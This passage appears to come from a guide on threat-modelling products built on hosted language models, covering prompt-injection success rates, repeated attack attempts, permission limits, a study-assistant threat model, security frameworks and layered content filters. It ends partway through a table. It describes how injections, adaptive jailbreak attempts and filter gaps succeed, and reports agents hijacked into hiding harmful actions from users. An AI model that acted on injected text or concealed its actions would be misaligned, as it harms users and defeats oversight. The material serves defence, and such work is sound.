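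The tracker now uses version 2.0 of the test, so July and December figures aren't directly comparable. In the December results, the two Gemini models came first and Anthropic's were close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also lists 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nemotron's poor result doesn't suggest that Nvidia's work with Gray Swan earned it favourable treatment.

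Two comparisons in the table suggest that filters against harmful content do little to stop prompt injection. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with stricter filters, yet its rate of successful injections was no lower. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's jailbreaks, but one in five injection attackers succeeded against it. A developer could have inferred almost nothing from its resistance to jailbreaks about how safely it could read email.

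#### What repeated attempts do

The success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% with a single attempt, a tenth of the rate within 15 attempts. Against the earlier Opus 4.5, a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within ten, and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and over 99% of the time in 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because some tasks are easy to attack and others are almost impossible. An average over many tasks is therefore a poor guide to one product. The refund assistant might resemble the tasks that nobody broke in 100 attempts or the ones that were broken immediately, and its developer can find out only by testing it.

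An attack's success rate per attempt can also make a weak model look strong. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, people broke Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4% of attempts. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 84% of the time. The 11.4% isn't directly comparable with the 94.3% in the table, because the competition wasn't limited to injections.

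Email lets attackers try many times with little effort. If 200 thieves each sent the furniture shop 15 emails and the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.3%, four or five thieves would succeed. This is only an illustration, because the test uses attacks that are better than most thieves could write. But a thief who finds a wording that works can sell it to the others.

#### Figures that are hard to compare

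OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, in which the user types the instruction, but only 97.13% of indirect ones. That is one failure in 10,000 for direct injections and about one in 35 for indirect ones. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) points out that the indirect figure matters most for agents that read outside content. Indirect attacks also succeeded more often in a large competition in spring 2025, working 27.1% of the time compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*.

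Providers often test with different attacks, so the same score, such as 97%, can reflect different levels of protection. VentureBeat compared safety documents and found that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with Gray Swan's attacks and 129 browser environments of its own, while OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.5 with an internal test of connections to other services.

In the best published result, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser tests. According to The Decoder, this required Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's own products that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without Auto Mode, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time on Opus 5 and 0.93% of the time on the smaller Sonnet 5. A developer who rents Opus 5 and builds neither layer should plan for the 3.7% rate. Even with both layers, zero successful attacks in 129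 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (at the 95% confidence level), assuming real attackers use only methods the testers thought of.

### Limiting what the model is allowed to do

A developer could scan incoming text and discard anything that looks like an injection, but this can make the product much less useful. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment that used such a tool with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Under one attack, the tool blocked most injections, but the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks because the discarded emails and documents also held information it needed. Without any attack or protection, the same model finished 61.86%.

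The researchers did better by retraining the model to check, before each action, whether the action served the user's request. The retrained model finished 64.95% of tasks when nobody was attacking. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks chosen as weak spots. A developer who uses a hosted model usually can't retrain it this way, but can limit what it can do.

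David C recommends designing for the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. OWASP's 2025 list of risks has a separate entry for this problem, *excessive agency*. It covers tools with functions the product doesn't need, permissions that are too broad, and actions the model can take without anyone's approval.

#### Minimal permissions

If the shop connects the assistant to its whole payment account, an attacker could use a successful prompt injection to pay an invented supplier. A narrower tool that can only refund existing orders would limit the attacker to those refunds.

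The drawback is that the assistant can no longer handle unusual requests. For example, a customer who wants half her refund as a gift voucher has to wait for an employee. This matters little to a shop whose customers nearly all ask for the same few things, but much more to a company selling a general office assistant, which people buy for tasks its developer didn't foresee.

#### Keeping outside text away from sensitive tools

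David C endorses a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the shop can't issue refunds, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

The shop can still automate refunds by dividing the work. A model with no tools reads the email and fills in a form with an order number and one of five reasons for the return. A separate program receives only the form and decides whether to give the refund. The thief's instruction about the card never reaches the program, because the form has no field for it. He can still get a false order number or reason into the form, so the program has to check both.

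This arrangement loses any information the form has no field for. Suppose a customer writes that two of her four chairs arrived scratched, and that she would keep one at a discount and return the other. An order number and a standard reason can't express this. A longer form would help, but if it included a free-text box and the second program passed that text to another model with tools, the injection could reach that model.

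#### Fixed rules outside the model

The refund tool can be designed to accept an order number but not a card number. It finds the original card in the database, confirms that the warehouse has received the table, and refunds no more than the price. These checks are ordinary code, so the wording of an email cannot override them. David C considers such safeguards more important than trying to keep malicious content from reaching the model.

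Honest customers whose cards have expired are now refused too. If three refunds in 100 need a different card, the shop has to keep a slower process for those three and make sure its staff don't enter a card number from an email without checking it. Rules also depend on accurate records, so if the warehouse forgets to log a returned table, the customer has to wait for her refund.

Fixed rules work well for refunds because the shop can define a correct refund in advance, though it can't do the same for an email that the assistant writes to a customer. Code can restrict the recipient to the address on the order and block attachments, but it can't check whether the shop meant to make the promises in the email.

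#### Human confirmation

An employee can approve each refund before the money is sent. If the shop makes 200 refunds a day and each check takes two minutes, that is almost seven hours of work, so the assistant saves very little. People who approve hundreds of nearly identical requests also tend to stop reading them. Requiring approval only for refunds above €300, or only when a customer wants the money sent to a different card, might reduce this to 20 checks and 40 minutes. Smaller thefts would then go through without review, and a thief who learned the limit could stay below it.

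The employee needs to see the facts from the order database, because a hijacked model can describe its own action misleadingly. An approval screen that showed only the model's summary, such as "refund for returned table", would have hidden the card number, the one detail that mattered. Gray Swan ran a competition that tested for this kind of deception, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results. An attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times in more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

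#### When the limits remove the product

The shop can adopt all four measures and still have a useful assistant, because most refunds are routine. A personal assistant that reads all of someone's email, browses any website and pays from their bank account is much harder to restrict. Customers buy it because it both reads outside text and has broad powers, so every restriction removes part of what they paid for. For such cases, David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

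## How should a developer build the threat model?

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on who uses the product, what it can do and what losses its developer could withstand. A threat model records the developer's answers so that colleagues can check and correct them.

Suppose a company sells a study assistant to teenagers aged 13 to 17. On a school day, 40,000 pupils send it five requests each, or 200,000 in all. They type questions or upload photographs of their homework. The assistant also reads worksheets that teachers upload and web pages it finds. Every Friday, it emails a progress report to each pupil's parent. The company has 15 employees and uses a model hosted by one provider. All figures about the company and its users are assumptions, which a real developer should replace with its own figures.

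### What needs protection

The company lists what it can't afford to lose, in order of importance:

1. The pupils' safety, above all from answers that could lead to injury or abuse.
2. The pupils' private information, including what they tell the assistant about their health and families.
3. A working product, since a pupil revising the night before an exam needs an answer that evening.
4. The company's account with the provider, which all 40,000 pupils depend on.
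5. The company's money. At a fifth of a cent per request, normal use costs $400 a day.

The order matters because these goals conflict. Staff who read conversations to look for danger intrude on pupils' privacy, and a stricter filter makes the product less useful for biology revision. Such conflicts are easier to settle in advance than during an emergency.

### Five people to plan for

| Person | What they want | How they reach the model | What the provider's filter does about them |
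|---|---|---|---|
| Curious teenager | To see what the assistant will say about sex, drugs or weapons | The chat box, under their own login | Blocks much of what the provider forbids, but nothing that only the company forbids |
| Abuser after free model access | Programming help or other work that would normally cost money | The chat box, through one or more pupil accounts | Usually nothing, because the requests are harmless |
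| Key thief | Access to use or resell, or a large bill for the victim | Directly, with the company's API key | Blocks some forbidden requests, which the provider attributes to the company |
| Outsider who plants content | To change what the assistant tells pupils or does | A worksheet or web page that the assistant reads | Little, unless the planted text asks for forbidden content |
| Careless colleague | To finish a task or settle a complaint quickly | The system prompt, the settings and the keys | Still blocks what the provider forbids, unless the colleague has loosened that filter too |

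The company should respond differently to each of these people. Limiting an account will probably drive away someone who wants free programming help, because the account will no longer be worth the trouble. The same response could be dangerous for a teenage girl who asks how many painkillers are fatal. She may be curious, or she may be thinking about suicide, and suspending her account would cut her off when she most needs an adult to notice.

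Someone who steals a key can use a great deal of capacity within minutes. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case reported by the security company CrowdStrike. In May 2026, an attacker with a stolen cloud login sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes before the service slowed the requests down. The study assistant handles that many in a day. At its prices, those two minutes would cost $400, and an hour at the same speed would cost $12,000. CrowdStrike did not give the final bill for the real attack.

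The stolen login didn't have access to the models at first, but the attacker widened its permissions. The company therefore has to protect the API key and every login that could give access to a model. Early signs of theft include requests to unfamiliar models or from unfamiliar regions, activity at odd hours, and tiny requests that only check whether the service is working.

The careless colleague can do more damage than any pupil, despite not being an attacker. For example, a teacher complains that the assistant won't discuss drug use in a set novel, and an employee deletes the whole rule about drugs from the system prompt, which affects every pupil.

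### Entry points and trust boundaries

An entry point is a place where someone can put text or commands into the system. A trust boundary separates parts of the system that different people control, so the company should check whatever crosses it. The study assistant has five such boundaries:

- *Between the pupil and the application.* Typed questions and photographs cross here. A login shows which account sent them, but not whether the pupil or an older brother was typing.
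- *Between outside authors and the application.* Web pages and worksheets cross here. A worksheet seems trustworthy because a teacher uploaded it, but the teacher may have copied it from a stranger's website.
- *Between the application and the provider.* Anyone who has the company's key can enter here, past every check in the application.
- *Between the model and whatever uses its output.* The output appears on the pupil's screen and in the Friday email.
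- *Between employees and the live product.* Anyone who can edit the system prompt alone can change the assistant for everyone.

Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) recommends asking, at each point where untrusted text reaches the model, what the worst outcome would be if the text contained malicious instructions. For the worksheet, the worst outcome could be a dangerous link on a pupil's screen or false statements in an email to a parent. If the model could choose the email's recipient, a stranger might receive a child's private conversations. The company avoids this by having ordinary software look up the parent's address in its database.

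*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classification of attacks on AI systems, also recommends treating a model as an untrusted component.

### The provider's filter as an outside dependency

The company can't inspect or repair the provider's filter. It should treat the filter like its electricity supply, as something it needs but doesn't control, and write down what it assumes about it:

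- The filter blocks most requests for material that the provider forbids. The most thorough published tests cover weapons and hacking, so the company has less evidence about sexual content or self-harm.
- The filter doesn't enforce the company's stricter rules for teenagers. Providers say this themselves.
- The application can recognise a block. This is true of the current provider but might not be true of another.
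- The provider may change the filter or withdraw the model without warning. Customers of Claude Fable 5 experienced both within a month.

For each of the four ways the filter can fail, the company names one employee who watches for the early sign and has the authority to act on it.

| Failure | Example | Early sign | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter misses harm | A pupil receives sexually explicit text | A complaint from a pupil or parent, or a bad answer in the weekly sample that staff read; the error log shows nothing | Safeguarding lead |
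| The filter blocks harmless use | A question about vaccines gets no answer | More refusals per 1,000 requests in one school subject; pupils rewording the same question | Product manager |
| The filter changes without notice | A chemistry worksheet that worked on Monday fails on Tuesday | Different results on a fixed set of test questions, although the company has changed nothing | Lead engineer |
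| The filter disappears with the model | No pupil gets an answer, or a substitute model answers with different filters | Errors or a notice from the provider; a different model name in the responses | On-call engineer |

Fixing one failure can cause another. If the model becomes unavailable and the on-call engineer switches to another provider's model within an hour, pupils can go back to work, but with a filter that nobody at the company has tested. That filter may let through more harm than the old one did. The safeguarding lead therefore needs a say in choosing the substitute model, preferably before anyone needs it.

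### How often will the filter fail?

The company can make a rough estimate from a few assumptions:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 200,000 | Assumption |
| Share that seek material the provider forbids | 1 in 5,000 | Assumption |
| Attempts a day | 40 | 200,000 / 5,000 |
| Share of attempts that the filter misses | 5% | Assumption |
| Missed attempts a day | 2 | 40 × 0.05 |
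| Share of harmless requests that the filter blocks | 0.05% | Assumption |
| Harmless requests blocked a day | About 100 | 199,960 × 0.0005 |

An average of two missed attempts a day is about 60 a month. Not every miss produces a harmful answer, because the model may still decline. If the misses are independent, about one day in seven will have none and about one day in 19 will have five or more, so a single bad day doesn't show that the filter has changed.

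The estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of requests that seek forbidden material and the filter's assumed miss rate. If one request in 50,000 seeks forbidden material and the filter misses 1% of them, the company should expect one miss every 25 days. If one request in 1,000 seeks it and the filter misses 20%, the company should expect 40 misses a day, a thousand times as many. The higher miss rate is plausible, since OpenAI's monitoring missed 19.4% of conversations about cyberattacks in a deliberately difficult set.

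A developer who reads only a few conversations at random can easily miss attempts to bypass the filters. If one request in 5,000 is an attempt, a random sample of 1,000 requests has an 82% chance of containing none. The developer will learn more by using software to flag suspicious conversations for staff to read, though it will then miss any attempts the software misses.

A developer who counts refusals can notice when the filter blocks many more harmless requests, but may not notice when it misses twice as many forbidden ones. On an average day the filter blocks 100 harmless requests and 38 forbidden ones, for a total of 138, and misses two forbidden requests. If a new version blocked twice as many harmless requests, the total would rise to 238 and the product manager would notice that day. If a new version missed four forbidden requests instead of two, the total would fall to 136, which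 is well within normal variation.

The company's own rules will probably fail more often than the provider's filter. Suppose one request in 500, or 400 a day, asks for something the provider allows but the company doesn't, such as a cocktail recipe. If the model follows the company's instructions 95% of the time, pupils get 20 answers a day that break the company's rules. Most will be milder than what the provider forbids, but they will be ten times as common as attempts at forbidden material that the filter misses.

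#### One persistent user

A daily average doesn't show what a persistent user can achieve. If each try has a 5% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 14% for three tries, 64% for 20 and 95% for 59.

The tries may not be independent, which can make the true figure higher or lower. A classifier tends to give similar scores to similar text. In the extreme case, it always misses 5% of topics and always catches the rest, so a pupil who asks about one topic 20 times has only a 5% chance of success.

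But people also learn from failure. If the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each try, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 96%. The same 5% chance on the first try can lead to an overall chance of anywhere from 5% to 96%, depending on how the filter and the user behave.

Users also learn from one another. If a pupil finds a wording that gets past the filter and 30 classmates copy it from a group chat, the company could have 32 misses that day instead of two, even though the filter hasn't changed.

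An average miss rate also combines people who try very different things. Suppose 36 of the 40 daily attempts come from curious pupils who each ask once, in plain words, and one gets through. The other four come from one determined user who disguises the request, and one of those gets through too. The average miss rate is still 5%, but the determined user's is 25%. If that user's tries are independent, four a day give a 99.7% chance of at least one success in a five-day school week, compared with 64% at the average rate.

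The company can use a provider's average to predict how many incidents the safeguarding lead will have to handle. To estimate what a determined person can get from the model, it needs results from testers who keep trying and adapt their approach.

### Ranking the risks

The study company ranks risks by the worst outcome it considers realistic, given the list of what needs protection, and then adjusts for frequency. Many organisations instead score likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, but the result is less precise than it looks because a harm score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a 2.

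| Rank | Risk | Assumed frequency | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pupil gets seriously harmful material | Some of the 60 misses a month | Injury to a child, and a claim against the company |
| 2 | A colleague weakens a check | Once a year | 400 unsuitable answers a day instead of 20, until someone notices |
| 3 | The filter blocks harmless questions | 100 a day | Usually annoyance, but a pupil who writes about abuse at home may get an empty screen |
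| 4 | The model disappears | Once in two years | 40,000 pupils without help, perhaps in exam week |
| 5 | Someone steals the key | Once in three years | A bill for thousands of dollars, and an outage while the company replaces the key |
| 6 | The filter changes without notice | Several times a year | New gaps or new false alarms until the tests reveal them |
| 7 | An outsider plants content | A few times a year | A misleading answer or link |
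| 8 | Someone uses the assistant for free | Most weeks | At 20,000 extra requests a day, $40 a day and unwelcome attention from the provider |

Reasonable people could order these differently, and ranking them by frequency alone would put blocked questions first. The company puts the careless colleague second because one mistake can affect every pupil, and a day with 400 unsuitable answers produces as many as 20 ordinary days.

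The ranking also depends on the assistant's design. Planted content ranks seventh only because the assistant can do so little. If the company let it message other pupils, content planted in one worksheet might spread through a whole school, and this risk would move near the top. The company should review the ranking whenever it adds a feature or changes models, not just once a year.

### The same exercise for an internal coding tool

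A software company uses the same hosted model in a tool for its own 300 programmers, who each send 100 requests a day. The tool reads the company's code, as well as documentation written by outsiders, and it can run commands. All its users are adults with employment contracts.

| Risk | Rank for the study assistant | Rank for the coding tool | Reason for the coding tool's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
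| An outsider plants content | 7 | 1 | The tool reads strangers' text and can act on it |
| A colleague weakens a check | 2 | 2 | An employee could give the tool access to live systems |
| Someone steals the key | 5 | 3 | Keys may sit on 300 programmers' machines |
| The filter blocks harmless work | 3 | 4 | Debugging and security work can resemble an attack |
| The model disappears | 4 | 5 | Programmers can work without it, though more slowly |
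| The filter changes without notice | 6 | 6 | Some tasks fail until someone finds out why |
| A user gets seriously harmful material | 1 | 7 | The company knows its users and can discipline them |
| Someone uses the tool for free | 8 | 8 | Outsiders can't log in |

False alarms are more common in the coding tool, though they rank slightly lower. If the filter blocks 1% of the tool's 30,000 daily requests, each programmer encounters one block a day on average. In the study assistant, about one pupil in 400 encounters a block each day. The coding tool's blocks waste time and money but are unlikely to leave anyone in danger.

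The provider's filter therefore matters much less to the coding tool's safety than to the study assistant's. A perfect filter against harmful content would remove the study assistant's greatest risk but leave the coding tool's top three risks almost unchanged. A company that owns both products and reuses one product's threat model for the other would focus on the wrong risks.

### What the published frameworks add

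Three organisations publish frameworks that a developer can use as a checklist of threats. All three cover attacks more fully than the ways a provider can fail its customers.

NIST's taxonomy, published in March 2025, helps developers describe attackers precisely. It distinguishes four goals: making a system unavailable, making it produce what the attacker wants, obtaining private information, and enabling misuse that the owner has tried to prevent. It also classifies attackers by what they control, such as requests to the model, documents the model reads, its training data or the model itself. The teenager and the author of a poisoned worksheet may both cause a bad answer, but the company has to stop them at different boundaries because the teenager acts through requests and the author through a document.

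In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave out how much risk is acceptable, which they say depends on the application. They also exclude failures that don't involve an attacker, but three of the study assistant's top four risks can occur without an attacker: a colleague's mistake, a false alarm and the loss of the model.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with countermeasures and case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so a threat model should record which version it is based on. A filter in ATLAS separates emerging techniques from mature ones, which helps a small team decide what to read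 first.

ATLAS is better than NIST's taxonomy at showing how the steps of an attack fit together. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one may stop several attacks. ATLAS also covers attackers who steal the developer's key. CrowdStrike, which classifies the attacks it observes by ATLAS technique, found that the most common technique for causing damage was *cost harvesting*, or running up a victim's AI bill. CrowdStrike sees only the attacks it investigates, so this doesn't show how often cost harvesting happens to ordinary developers. The developer also needs ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, to cover the theft of the login itself. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists new AI-related techniques in ATT&CK's October release.

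OWASP's list of the ten greatest risks for applications built on language models is the shortest of the three frameworks and the easiest to start with. OWASP (2026) links each edition's risks to other frameworks, including NIST's and ATLAS. In the August 2026 edition, prompt injection is still first and disclosure of sensitive information is second. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and *unbounded consumption*, which covers uncontrolled use of a model at the developer's expense, rose from tenth to sixth.

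The order of OWASP's list is mostly based on expert opinion. According to Citadelo, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, but gave them only 25% of the weight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP explains that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks become public. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the experts had overrated the danger. Vulnerability databases also mainly record software flaws, so they probably wouldn't include a one-off harmful answer to a teenager. The list is therefore a good guide to what can go wrong, but its ranking is a poor estimate of how often each problem occurs.

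The table shows where each framework covers the study assistant's risks:

| Risk | NIST taxonomy | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil words a request to get forbidden material | Misuse enablement | Covered | Prompt injection, which OWASP defines broadly enough to include jailbreaks |
| An outsider plants content | Covered, under several goals | Covered | Prompt injection and excessive agency |
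| Someone steals the key | Not covered, because the theft doesn't exploit the model | Covered | Partly, under unbounded consumption |
| Someone uses the assistant for free | Partly, as misuse | Partly | Unbounded consumption |
| A colleague weakens a check | Not covered if accidental | Not covered if accidental | Partly, if the change gives the model too much power |
| The filter blocks harmless use | Not covered | Not covered | No entry |
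| The filter changes or the model disappears | Not covered | Not covered | No separate entry; supply chain is the closest |

The last two rows matter most to a developer who builds on a hosted model. A company could work through all three frameworks and still have no plan for its model becoming unavailable.

#### Filling in the template is not enough

Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) says that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook risks or turn threat modeling into a box-ticking exercise. Box-ticking can still happen with a good vocabulary. For example, Cervigni's *LLM Adoption*, a personal template written with generative AI, takes its threats largely from OWASP's 2025 list, but it marks all 13 as "always valid" and gives four the same severity score of 9.8 out of 10. One of those four is data and model poisoning, which scores well above a bypass of abuse monitoring.

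The study company doesn't train a model, so it can do little about poisoned training data, but it should expect pupils to test the filters every day. The template also lists only two types of attacker, malicious users and outsiders without an account, which leaves out careless colleagues. Teams can start from such a template, but they should delete what doesn't apply, add their own users and ask who would notice each failure.

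### Can a small developer rely on the provider?

A developer with two employees may object that this is too much work for such a small company. The provider has specialists, sees far more attacks and has spent thousands of hours testing its filters. A small company that writes its own filter will probably catch little that the provider misses and block more honest customers, so the time might be better spent on the product.

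This is right for some products. Suppose two people sell a tool that suggests headlines for estate agents' advertisements. It handles 500 requests a day, reads only what the customer types and can't take any action. Under the same assumptions as for the study assistant, someone seeks forbidden material once every ten days, and one of these requests gets past the filter about once every 200 days. The user is an adult who could probably find similar material elsewhere.

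Relying on the provider's filter is reasonable if all of the following are true:

- The users are adults, and the provider's rules are strict enough for the product.
- The model reads no text from strangers and has no access to private data.
- The model can't take actions that would be costly or hard to reverse.
- The business could survive without the model for a few weeks.

Even then, the two owners have to protect their API key, limit their spending and decide who reads the provider's emails. A content filter does none of this. They can write the whole threat model on one page in an afternoon.

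The objection is also partly right for larger companies. The study company has no expertise in biological weapons and couldn't test a filter for them safely, so it should leave that subject almost entirely to the provider. It should spend its effort on what suits a 13-year-old, which it knows far more about than the provider does.

However, having a small team doesn't reduce the danger to users. If two people ran the study assistant for 40,000 teenagers, the same two requests a day would get past the provider's filter, and fewer adults would be available to notice them. If the two couldn't afford someone to read reports from pupils and parents, they should offer fewer features or accept fewer pupils until they could.

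## Which controls reduce the remaining risk, and how can they be tested?

The company that sells the study assistant can limit who uses the model, how much they use it and which answers pupils see, though it can't repair its provider's filter. Each control addresses only some of the failures in the company's threat model.

| Control | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
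| API key kept on the company's server and replaced regularly | Theft of the key | Theft of a login that can create new keys | A mistake during replacement stops the product |
| Spending cap | A ruinous bill | Stolen use up to the cap | Pupils lose the assistant once spending reaches the cap |
| Login for every user | Free use by strangers | Shared and borrowed logins | Some pupils give up at registration |
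| Limits per user | Persistent attempts, resale of access | One person with many accounts | A few honest users run out |
| Pseudonymous identifier sent to the provider | Suspension of the whole company for one user's abuse | The abuse itself, until the provider notices | The provider can link one pupil's requests |
| Narrow scope | Requests unrelated to the product | Harmful requests that look like schoolwork | Refusals of reasonable but unusual questions |
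| The company's own filter | Material that the provider allows or misses | Blind spots that both filters share | False alarms |
| Logs and an incident plan | Slow discovery and slow repair | Harm to the first person affected | Privacy and staff time |
| Tested second model | Loss of the first model | Gaps in the second model's filter | A second contract and more testing |

A company whose assistant can take actions also needs the permission limits described earlier for the furniture shop.

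### Keys, caps and accounts

If the company put its API key inside the phone app, anyone who downloaded the app could extract it. The app should send each question to the company's server, which adds the key and forwards the request. Replacing the key every 30 days also locks out an undetected thief, on average 15 days after the theft. That is too slow to stop an attacker like the one in CrowdStrike's case, who sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

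A spending cap limits the loss from a stolen key. Pupils normally use $400 worth of the model a day, so the company might set a cap of $1,000. At the speed CrowdStrike reported, a thief who used the key in the evening would use up the remaining $600 in three minutes. The company would owe $1,000 instead of many thousands, but 40,000 pupils would have no assistant until someone replaced the key and raised the cap. Using separate keys for testing and the live product, each with its own cap, makes one theft less likely to stop everything. The company should also check whether the provider's cap stops requests or only triggers a warning email.

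Pupils send five requests a day on average. With a daily limit of 50 per account, a relay would need 400 accounts to send 20,000 requests a day. A limit on refused attempts also helps against repeated tries. In the earlier example, where each try had an independent 5% chance of success, stopping someone after three tries instead of 20 cuts the overall chance from 64% to 14%. But a pupil revising the immune system can also get three refusals, all false alarms, so the third refusal should alert an employee before it locks anyone out.

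The company should identify each pupil to the provider by a random code and keep the list that links codes to names. A code calculated from an email address by a public formula is weaker, because anyone with a list of addresses can repeat the calculation.

Limiting the assistant to the school curriculum makes it less attractive to resellers, since few people will pay for a model that discusses nothing else. But the rule needs an exception. If a girl writes that her stepfather hits her, the assistant should give her the number of a helpline. Replying that it can only help with schoolwork would be a serious failure.

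### Why a second filter adds less than it seems to

Suppose the provider's filter misses 5% of harmful requests, and the company adds its own filter, which misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both filters miss 1% of harmful requests (0.05 × 0.20). If the company's filter misses everything that the provider's filter misses, the combined miss rate stays at 5%.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, both filters miss

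*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The study assistant receives about 1,200 attempts at forbidden material in 30 days, so the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between misses | Share that both filters miss | Misses in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 22 |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 33 |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 43 |
| 0.46 (complete overlap) | 5.0% | 60 |

The correlation can't reach 1 here because the miss rates differ. The second filter is already useless at a correlation of 0.46, though that figure might sound moderate.

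Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on AI agents miss the same actions. Yang tested four language models acting as judges, and a set of 174 fixed rules, on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of those 560, and 5.2% got past both, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one judge, about what independent errors would produce.

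Rules match patterns in the text, while the judges interpret its meaning, which may be why they made different mistakes. Choosing a judge from another company hardly helped, since a DeepSeek model overlapped with the other judges about as much as they did with one another. The provider's classifier and most filters that a developer can buy are trained models, so the study company should expect them to miss some of the same attacks. A plain rule, such as removing any link to a website outside an approved list, is more likely to catch attacks that those models miss.

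Rules can also fail badly outside the area they were written for. Yang's rules missed 52.9% on a separate set of actions, mostly in cloud computing. Adding a pack of cloud rules reduced the overall miss rate but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through, so a developer can't judge an extra layer by its accuracy alone. Yang also didn't test against people who adapt to the defences. Someone who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them matches.

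#### False alarms add up

A second filter also adds false positives. If the provider blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, the company's filter blocks 1%, and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.9995 × 0.99, or 1.05%. If the errors overlap completely, the rate is still 1%. Pupils would lose at least 2,000 harmless answers a day, compared with about 100 with the provider's filter alone.

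Safeguards can interfere with each other too. Alotaibi and Ahmed added seven to Vicuna-7B, a small and now old open model, and sent it 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. When each safeguard ran alone, the system refused between 8 and 39 prompts, and 60 prompts were refused under at least one safeguard. When all seven ran together, the system refused 83, including 23 that had passed every safeguard separately. Two of the safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, which altered what the others checked.

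Estimates from separate tests also understated how often attacks succeed. Without the strongest safeguard, attackers were estimated to get past the other six 47% of the time, but they succeeded 57% of the time against the assembled system. A hosted product with two filters is much simpler, but its developer should still test the whole product as a pupil would use it.

### Filters that a developer can run

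The cheapest filters run on an ordinary processor and score a request by the words and letter sequences it contains. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, estimated that the cheapest one they tried cost $0.17 per million requests, or about three cents a day for the study assistant. It caught 95.5% of attacks when its training and test examples came from the same nine public collections, but 27.0% when the researchers trained it on four of those collections and tested it on the other five.

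A cascade wouldn't necessarily fix this, because another lightweight classifier in the study scored 72.2% of the unfamiliar attacks as harmless with high confidence and would never have passed them to the next stage. Mamba-130M, a small neural network, caught 97.5% of the unfamiliar attacks. But that test contained only 100 harmless requests, and the published accuracy and precision imply that Mamba wrongly flagged about 40 of them.

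Ready-made filters can miss attacks they weren't designed to detect. Majhi and colleagues found that the smallest version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught almost none of the attacks in their collections. It is designed to detect harmful content, but many of the prompts only told a model to ignore its rules. Meta's Prompt Guard is designed to detect such instructions, but it flagged all 100 harmless requests in the unfamiliar test.

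*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) tested two better-known filters in August 2025, using each separately to protect an open Llama model. The filters were OpenAI's moderation service, which checked both requests and answers, and Llama Guard 3. One attack method still succeeded more than half the time against each, although an attack counted as successful if any of many attempts worked. OpenAI's filter also clearly increased refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The protected model was small and the tests are more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about today's filters.

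Newer guard models (language models trained to classify harmful text) have not solved the problem. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* compares 15 of them in one run. The table gives the error rates for four of these models on two of the paper's test sets.

| Guard model | Harmless flagged, set 1 | Harmful missed, set 1 | Harmless flagged, set 2 | Harmful missed, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
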